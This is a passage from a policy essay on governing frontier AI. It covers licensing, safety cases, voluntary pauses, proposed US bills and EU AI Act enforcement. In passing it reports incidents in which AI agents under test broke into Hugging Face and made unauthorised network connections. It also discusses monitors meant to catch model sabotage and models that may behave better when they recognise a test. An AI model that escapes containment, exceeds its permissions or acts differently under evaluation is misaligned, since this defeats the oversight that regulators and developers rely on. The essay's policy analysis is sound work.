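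Licensing narrows the regulator's task to a few large projects. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might license the release of frontier models, and perhaps their development, much as they license airlines and banks. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023 but might become justified as models grew more dangerous.

### How a licence would work

The developer first applies for permission to do something specific, such as train a model of a given size or sell access to it. The application describes the data centres, the security measures and the planned safeguards. The law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline for a decision. If the application is then approved automatically, an understaffed regulator will license models it has never examined, but if it is refused automatically, the delays could unintentionally halt the industry.

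The developer then submits its safety case. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, the developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even if it could do harm, or that other, trusted AI systems judge it safe. The argument from weakness is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. After that, the developer needs good containment or a safe design to get its licence, which gives it a reason to invest in them.

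Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance that its model will attempt serious sabotage and claims that each of two monitors would miss 5% of attempts. If the monitors fail independently, the chance of undetected sabotage is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 40,000. If both monitors learned from the same data, the second might miss half of what the first misses, which would raise the chance to 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1 in 4,000. An examiner should therefore check both how well each safeguard works and whether they share a weakness.

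Next, independent testers try to prove the safety case wrong. They look for ways around the safeguards and retrain a copy of the model to see whether it has abilities it did not show at first. The regulator, rather than the developer, should choose these testers, for the same reason it should choose auditors.

The regulator can then approve the application, refuse it, or approve a narrower use. Anderljung and colleagues expected that it would often be right to allow release with extra safeguards. The licence might limit who can use the model, and require the developer to monitor it and to apply again before retraining it or giving it new tools.

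The regulator also needs a way to withdraw permission if the developer breaks these conditions or somebody discovers a new danger. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model, so permission to publish weights is permanent in practice and should require stronger evidence.

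### When the developer should need permission

A licence could apply at any of three points, or at all of them:

| Permission needed before | Evidence available | Harm it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Planned compute and data, security measures, tests of earlier models | Theft of the weights; creation of a dangerous model | Nobody can test the model yet |
| Internal deployment | Tests of the trained model | Harm by agents inside the company; unsafe use in building a successor | The model has done little real work |
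| Release | The same tests, plus a record of internal use | Misuse by customers; publication of dangerous weights | A thief or the model itself may already have done harm |

The most familiar arrangement requires a licence only for release, which is too late to prevent some of the dangers. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that someone could steal a model before release, and that a company might use one internally without ever releasing it. The 2026 breaches during testing strengthen the case for requiring permission earlier.

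In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that companies assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and that the authorities be able to block releases or deployments that pose unacceptable risks, according to ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve future models. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

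The length of the wait matters most if AI makes development very fast. If building a new model took no time at all, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow about four. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. However, a developer could avoid it by making many improvements, none significant on its own, so the rule would have to count their combined effect.

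OpenAI's leaders have proposed requiring developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each capability threshold. At the first, they would have to show that they can reliably monitor the model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 10 equally likely continuations.

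A regulator could not rely on this measure alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published figures on its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits, and it remains a voluntary commitment unless a public body gets that power.

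### Why medicines and aircraft are imperfect models

Drug regulation shows what prior approval can achieve. In 1960, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration had no proof that the sedative thalidomide was dangerous, but she refused to approve it because the company's evidence was too weak. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale.

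But Kelsey was judging a fixed product, while a developer can retrain a model after approval or connect it to new tools. Drug regulators also know which outcomes to measure, such as survival, and can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Experts have not agreed on a comparable measure of safety for a general-purpose model.

Testing alone is also a poor way to rule out rare failures. If a system fails with probability p in each test, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

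n ≈ 3/p.

Showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million would take about three million. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when it recognises a test.

Aviation regulators have the same problem. They expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer can fly the three billion hours of tests needed to demonstrate that. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and the physics of flight. They can't do this for a neural network, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates.

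Regulators would therefore rely more on judgement when licensing an AI than when approving a drug or an aircraft, which is a good reason to grant permission in stages. Drug companies test a medicine on a few dozen people before giving it to thousands, and an AI developer could likewise start with a small group of monitored users.

### Pauses that companies chose

In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. In their letter, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the signatories asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all key developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did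 not agree quickly, but no such pause followed.

Anthropic had made a narrower promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but withdrew it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That month, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, both would slow down only if others did.

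OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work later that year. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this pause covered training aimed at deployment. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. In September, it paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

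Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In November, it postponed the initial training of its next model until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the company's plans, Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

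Customers can see whether a company has released a model, but not whether it has started training one. To confirm the training pauses, an outsider would have needed access to the companies' computing records. METR's recent review of Anthropic, in which its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff, suggests that such access is possible. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have the year before.

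In his September essay, Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. They could confirm that a pause was real, but without a law they could not stop the company from ending it. He also called for companies and governments to coordinate the pace of development, and for international cooperation. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees of AI companies, also called for slower development.

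A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its competitors. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would give up about half its lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so at least one rival kept releasing models. Investors did not obviously object to Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have affected the price.

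### From relinquishment to caps on computing

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that humanity might have to give up at least some AGI research, along with parts of nanotechnology and genetics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil opposed such broad relinquishment but supported a "fine-grained" version that would ban dangerous aspects of a technology and allow general work to continue.

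*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes capping the computation used to train a system at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which it runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The speed cap matters because a system can also become dangerous by working very fast. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as in the earlier example, 250,000 chips would reach the speed cap. A developer training at that rate would use up the training allowance in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

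Aguirre would enforce the caps through law and security features in AI chips, which only a handful of companies make. Developers could still build powerful tools, as long as no tool combined high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. But as with compute thresholds, regulators would have to lower fixed caps as methods improved, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby against each reduction.

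In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The proposed ban resembles a licence whose conditions no developer can yet meet. The statement did not specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

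### The proposals before Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause, followed by a licensing system. Companies would need authorisation from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to develop advanced models, and its approval before deploying each one, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a company to disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet.

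The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department could adjust each year. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Unless the bill exempts repairs, developers could not retrain a released model to fix a safety flaw during the pause. An administration that disliked the new department could also prolong the pause by not filling its posts.

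Defining superintelligence is even harder. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Some people would say existing models already qualify. The Standard describes the House bill as covering systems that surpass human abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring also list more specific criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research and to enter secure systems without authorisation. Existing models have shown some of that ability, so the bill's reach depends heavily on how many criteria a system must meet.

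Under Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. With penalties this severe, developers need to know in advance what is illegal. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, supporters include staff at several AI companies, among them an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. Their support is notable because the bill's pause could stop their own work.

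Other proposals target a single activity, so they are closer to Kurzweil's version of relinquishment. Crowell & Moring report that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Any such law would have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from the ordinary help AI gives researchers. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so a ban on all AI assistance would disrupt most of the company's programming.

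The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is milder, requiring developers to take part in a federal testing programme before they deploy models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it, according to a summary by CongressDocket.

The White House opposes all these bills. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, so a licensing law would probably need enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

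### Has humanity ever given up a technology?

Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that relinquishing AGI would have no precedent. The writer Bill McKibben had offered several cases as precedents. China abandoned ocean voyages in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries more recently turned away from the insecticide DDT, the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that the United States grows modified crops widely. DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, but AGI probably does not.

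These replies show that relinquishment is rarely permanent, but a temporary halt could still be useful. If Japan did without most firearms for two centuries, its halt lasted far longer than most advocates of an AI pause would need. But Japan was unusually isolated for much of that time, whereas AI developers have rivals only months behind.

The objection is also weaker against narrower bans. Most countries have renounced biological weapons without giving up vaccines or other peaceful biotechnology. The sociologist James Hughes considered this a poor precedent for banning AGI because there would be no comparable dividing line. Aguirre answers that specialised or closely supervised tools could replace AGI, much as other chemicals replaced CFCs. This is plausible for tasks such as drug discovery, but less so for the long, unsupervised work that customers want agents to do. A ban on superintelligence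 would be easier to maintain if it allowed most of those uses.

### Costs, incumbents and concentrated power

The most direct drawback of requiring permission is that it delays or prevents benefits. Suppose a model would provide $20 billion in benefits each year, and a review delays it by three months. The delay costs $5 billion, so the review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than half a percentage point. Reviewing a model that poses almost no risk of disaster would therefore do more harm than good, which is why licensing suits only the most dangerous models. Amodei rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

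Licensing may also protect established companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that large laboratories can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules themselves. He also complains that Amodei writes for pages about making AI trustworthy but never discusses the officials who would control it. A high threshold exempts most start-ups, but not one that wants to challenge the leaders. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. The law could also give the regulator a deadline and let rejected applicants appeal to a court.

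Concentration of power is a more serious objection. If only a few companies are allowed to build the most capable systems, they could gain unusual influence over the economy and politics. The government that chooses them would gain power too, especially if it exempted its own military laboratories or favoured its political allies. OpenAI argues that competition helps prevent such concentration.

Competition also raises the risk of an accident. In one case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, cutting the number of teams from five to two removes the risk of disaster, but it leaves two companies in charge of the technology. Choosing the right number of licences can't solve both problems, so a regulator also needs rules on how licensees use their power. It could require them to sell access on equal terms, and it could apply the same safety rules to government laboratories.

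A ban without exemptions avoids creating a privileged group, at least within the country that adopts it. An unregulated race may not spread power widely either. Aguirre expects it to concentrate power in a handful of companies, and perhaps eventually in the AI systems themselves. Licensing should therefore be compared with a race whose winner no official can restrain. A regulator can close a licensed company, but this is an advantage only if the regulator is itself answerable to courts and voters.

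Pauses can also create a problem that researchers call a hardware overhang. If developers stop training but keep buying chips, they will have much more computing power when the pause ends. If the largest training runs would otherwise grow fourfold each year, developers could increase the size of their runs sixteenfold at once after a two-year pause. They would skip the intermediate models in which they would have noticed new dangers. Anderljung and colleagues recommended avoiding such large jumps between generations of models.

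The overhang would probably be smaller in practice, because a company that can't train new models has less reason to buy chips. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would reduce it further by stopping the construction of new AI data centres, though it would also restrict harmless uses of AI. A less disruptive solution is to end the pause gradually. If the regulator doubled the limit on the size of training runs every six months, the sixteenfold increase would take two years, and the regulator could stop raising the limit if a new model proved dangerous.

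## Enforcing the rules against known developers

A company that trains frontier models is easy to find, since it has offices, customers and large data centres. A regulator still has to learn that the company broke the law, obtain its records, assess them, order a correction, impose a penalty and defend that penalty in court. If the regulator fails at any of these steps, the company may escape punishment.

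The EU offers the best test so far. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrections (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The office can also make a developer withdraw a model from the EU market. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their point of contact was, although the deadline was August 2025.

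### Learning of a breach

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. But in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials say that OpenAI and Anthropic both informed them before going public. The officials are better placed to know, but on either account the Commission found out because a company chose to disclose it.

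The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, a complaints tool for the public and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These help when someone outside management knows what happened, but not when nobody has noticed, as in the first weeks after the Medicare breach.

A public body can monitor tests more closely when it runs them itself. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that in July, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute spotted an agent's unauthorised activity in traffic leaving the institute's network and contained the incident within about an hour. They could see the traffic because the institute was running the test. No regulator has a comparable view of developers' private tests.

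### Obtaining the records

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, probably on the 24th. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers and so had reason to follow the matter closely, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Wright gives the same one. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is probably the day the Commission publicly confirmed the requests, which is how Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) describes it.

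Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

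The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been that summer, whether they had affected European organisations, and how each company had changed its risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* dates the replies to 24 November, four months after the first disclosure.

A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refusing to answer is itself punishable. Without these penalties, the regulator may have no way to discover what is missing. But a developer that keeps poor records can answer truthfully and still reveal very little, so the law also has to specify which records to keep.

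### Judging them

Officials need access to a model to check what its developer has written about it. Before August, they had to rely on developers' goodwill for that access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos had produced no such offer. At that time the EU had a law but no access to Mythos, and the UK's institute was the only public body in Europe to have tested the model directly. The institute has no power to compel developers, but it had the staff and the working relationships.

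Article 92 of the EU AI Act authorizes the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are insufficient. In practice, this requires computing power, secure premises and people who can draw out abilities that a model does not readily show. Access also creates a security risk, because a thief who could not break into the developer's network might break into the regulator's.

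Officials will depend for some time on tests that the developer ran or paid for. Virkkunen said that models had become harder to evaluate, and that the Commission had sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work. Guidance can make the results more comparable, but if a company ran a test five times and reported the best result, an official could learn this only from the computing logs or from the staff who ran it. McNeil (2026) notes in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission may interview a company's employees during an investigation. Those interviews may prove more valuable than more documents.

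### The people available

In early 2025, the AI Office had about 85 staff, about 30 of whom worked on carrying out the AI Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 and noted that the UK's institute already had over 150. By mid-2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission announced another 38 staff in July. If about ten developers build the most advanced models, the safety unit has roughly four people for each developer, or eight if all 38 join it.

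Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the office with the Commission's Digital Services Act enforcement team, which was larger and had years of experience in competition cases. In the spring, some of the AI Office's own officials thought it was too small and too junior in the EU's hierarchy to manage a major crisis, according to a Politico report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

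Low pay is part of the EU AI Office's hiring problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's job postings, lightly taxed but far below what a frontier developer pays an experienced researcher. The office still recruited specialists from Oxford, Google and the UK's institute, so some people will accept lower pay. It took much longer to appoint a lead scientific adviser. That post was vacant when Transformer wrote the article, but the Commission has since filled it.

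The contracts are also short. A recruitment notice from the European Commission (2026) offers one year at first, with extensions up to six years in total. Officials who become good at the job must then leave, and their most likely employers are the companies they have been inspecting.

Some public AI institutes would need legal powers as well as money to become regulators. Britain's began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. Both test models by agreement with developers, and neither can fine them. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the attorney general brings cases, but neither specialises in evaluating AI models. New York's new office at least belongs to a department that has long examined banks and insurers.

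### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Commission's most obvious case is legally difficult because it may have to show that the Act applies to a model that no customer could buy. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

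Huxiu sets out the case against applying the EU AI Act to unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The duties fall on the provider, defined as whoever places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. If we read these definitions together, an unreleased model has no provider, so nobody owes duties for it.

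Andrš argues that unreleased models may still fall under the Act. The preamble supports this by exempting a developer's own use of a model only if that use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a commercial product, or generates training data for one, might not qualify. Article 55 also requires providers of the riskiest models to assess risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell such models, so they are providers even if they keep other models unreleased. Their lawyers could reply that Article 55 covers only the development of the models they sell, not of separate experimental models.

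A Commission official has offered a compromise, according to Punto Informatico. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act will apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This fits the text badly, because the Act defines supply as happening in the course of a commercial activity, and it is hard to describe a break-in that way. The duty to take precautions would also take effect only when the precautions failed.

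The Commission could more safely argue that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a possibility that people familiar with the matter raised with Bloomberg. It would then examine how the company managed its risks and would not need to prove that the escaped model was ever on the market. Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, so the Commission could also compare their conduct with the plans they wrote. A court might still side with the companies. The surest remedy is to amend the definition. Huxiu describes Illinois's law as naming development among its triggers, so legislators can make this change in a few words, though that law's main disclosure duties start only with deployment.

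### From formal proceedings to a final judgment

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. By then it had not fined anyone under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Even if proceedings open on time, about five months will have passed since the first disclosure. The Commission must then send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. In a comparable case under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. At that pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would learn their penalties around the end of 2028, when the models involved will probably be obsolete.

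Companies can then appeal. Google lost its final appeal over a €2.4 billion competition fine in 2024, seven years after the Commission imposed it. In the same year, the EU's highest court upheld the annulment of a €1.06 billion fine imposed on Intel in 2009. A small office has to write every decision to withstand such an appeal, which is one reason it works slowly.

Orders can work faster than fines. Under Article 93, the Commission can discuss a systemic risk with the developer and make any promises it offers legally binding. The developer avoids a finding of guilt, and the public gets the safeguard sooner. But the developer drafts the first version of its own remedy, so officials need enough expertise to recognise a poor one.

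International comparisons of AI policy don't help much in judging whether enforcement works, because they mostly score the texts of laws and strategies. The EU's text would get the same score even if the AI Office never opened a case.

### When a fine deters

Suppose that a developer gains G by breaking a rule, for instance by skipping a test and releasing a model early. If the regulator penalises it with probability p, and the fine is F, breaking the rule stops being profitable when

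p × F > G.

The AI Act caps fines for breaching the duties on general-purpose models at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' worth. A company whose turnover has since tripled earns that much in less than four days. The €15 million cap applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover, and it can hurt them far more. For a start-up with €100 million, it amounts to about 55 days of turnover.

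American states set fixed amounts. The table applies the limits to an imaginary developer with $30 billion in revenue:

| Law | Highest fine | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, here $900 million | 11 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 18 minutes; 53 minutes |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 18 minutes |

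Illinois's limit would have to be hundreds of times higher than those of the other two states to change the comparison. A state could multiply its fines by counting each false statement, or each day of delay, as a separate violation. But California would need to count 900 violations to match the European maximum, and judges might refuse to divide one failure into so many.

The probability matters as much as the amount. Suppose the regulator has a 30% chance of learning of a breach, an 80% chance of then getting adequate records, a 70% chance of proving its case, an 80% chance of deciding to impose the fine, and an 80% chance of winning the appeal. Together these give

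p = 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.11.

The expected fine is then about $97 million, even if the Commission always imposes the maximum. If the early release is worth $500 million, the developer can expect to gain about $400 million by breaking the rule. For a $900 million fine to deter it, the regulator would need an overall chance of success of about 56%. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has enough cases to estimate the real ones. But any regulator that rarely hears of breaches will face the same difficulty.

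A slow case can raise the maximum fine but weaken its deterrent effect. In EU competition cases, the maximum is based on turnover in the year before the decision. If the courts interpret the AI Act the same way, a developer whose annual turnover grew from $10 billion to $30 billion during the case would face a maximum fine of $900 million instead of $300 million. However, managers tend to give little weight to a penalty that may arrive after they have left.

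### Why market access may weigh more

Suppose the same developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. If the Commission bars its models, the lost sales exceed the largest possible fine after 0.03 ÷ 0.2 = 0.15 years, or 55 days. If revenue has tripled since the previous year, this takes only 18 days, because the fine is based on last year's revenue. Both periods are somewhat longer in practice, because the company saves the cost of serving those customers. The losses from a ban also keep growing until the company complies, while a fine is a known sum that it can set aside in advance.

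A threat to ban a company's models works only if the company believes it. European businesses that had built their services on a banned model would suffer at once and complain to the officials who imposed the ban. The EU relies heavily on American software, as McNeil notes, and has no easy substitute for the best models. A targeted order, such as a ban on one model or on its use as an autonomous agent, would do less damage, so the threat of one would be more believable.

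### What the calculation leaves out

Looking only at fines makes enforcement seem weaker than it is. An investigation also takes up managers' time, worries customers and gives victims evidence for their own lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock-market listings in August, according to Wright, and companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious legal proceedings. Many employees also want to obey the law whatever the fine. Lawfare argues that platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission began requesting information and publishing preliminary findings, well before any large penalty.

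Other omissions have the opposite effect. If managers believe that the first company to build a much more capable system will dominate the industry, G may be far larger than a few months' profit. The formula also assumes that somebody weighed the gain against the penalty. A company that accidentally misconfigured a test did not, and the threat of a fine can only encourage it to check its work more carefully. A fine that cancels the developer's gain may still be much smaller than the harm. To make a company take full account of a harm H, the expected penalty has to equal H, which requires a fine of H/p. With p at 0.11, that is about nine times the harm, which no company could pay after a catastrophe.

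### The American inquiry

The United States has no federal law on frontier safety, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. If a company tells customers that it follows a safety plan and then ignores the plan, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. This gives some legal force to commitments that are otherwise voluntary.

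The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy practices in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking that order, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. The American route can therefore lead to a heavier penalty than the AI Act allows, but in Facebook's case it took seven years and two offences.

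How far the inquiry goes may depend on politics. President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, and without them it is less likely to pursue a case the White House dislikes. By early December, the inquiry had not led to any federal charge against a frontier developer.

### Lobbying, capture and foreign pressure

Developers can weaken enforcement before a regulator opens its first case. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the bill capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After industry objections and negotiations with the governor, the final version lowered the caps to $1 million and $3 million.

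Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, is harder to observe. It can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on developers for information, early access to models and future jobs have reasons to stay on good terms with them. The contrast in May between OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's hesitation illustrates the danger. While access is a favour, officials may be reluctant to antagonise the company that grants it. A legal right to access reduces that pressure, but only if officials use it routinely, so that a demand does not look like an accusation.

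The EU also faces pressure from the US government. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, the State Department barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four other Europeans from entering the United States. Axios (2026) reported that the administration urged other countries at a G20 meeting in September 2026 not to copy the European approach. Virkkunen replied that the United States was arriving at many of the same safeguards through state laws and court cases.

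It is unclear how much this pressure has achieved. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. American companies welcomed the delay, but the EU also had practical reasons for it, since the technical standards were not ready. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, and it sent its first questions three weeks after gaining the power to do so. If the Commission opens proceedings against two of America's most prominent companies, that will show some independence. A settlement with weak conditions would be stronger evidence that the pressure had worked than a delay of a few weeks.

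### Inspectors inside the companies

Regulators could address these problems by stationing inspectors where the work happens. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every site with an operating reactor. They walk through the plant, read its logs and attend meetings, so they don't have to wait for the operator to report a fault. In an AI company, resident inspectors could watch tests as they run, see results left out of reports, and confirm that a model under test is cut off from the internet.

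If inspectors raised the chance of learning of a breach from 30% to 90%, the expected fine in the earlier example would triple to about $290 million. That is still less than the $500 million gain, so fines would not be a sufficient deterrent even with inspectors. The main advantage of inspectors is speed. An inspector who sees a badly isolated test can have it stopped the same afternoon, whereas in December the Commission was still reading letters about incidents from the summer.

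The evaluators Amodei has proposed would have similar access, but the company could dismiss them unless a law let the regulator appoint them. Ten inspectors at each of ten developers would cost $50 million a year even at $500,000 each, which is several times the AI Office's advertised salaries. The developers could easily pay this through a levy.

Inspectors who work alongside the people they inspect can also become sympathetic or complacent. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on a set of trades in 2012 even though dozens of federal examiners were assigned to the bank. The nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector may stay at one site, normally to seven years, and sends other teams to check the same plants. Two years might be a better limit at AI companies because they change so quickly, if the regulator can train replacements fast enough.

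## Finding development that is hidden, small or spread out

Audits, fines and resident inspectors only work against developers that the regulator can find. Scherer argued in 2016 that AI developers would be harder to find than the sources of most public dangers of the twentieth century. Nuclear plants and chemical works needed expensive sites and workers on site, so officials could easily tell who was creating a risk and where. But AI research can be discreet, needing little visible infrastructure. It can be diffuse, with people in many places working on the same component. It can also be discrete, with components made separately, years apart and with no plan to combine them. And it can be opaque, since the workings of a finished system may be secret and hard to reconstruct.

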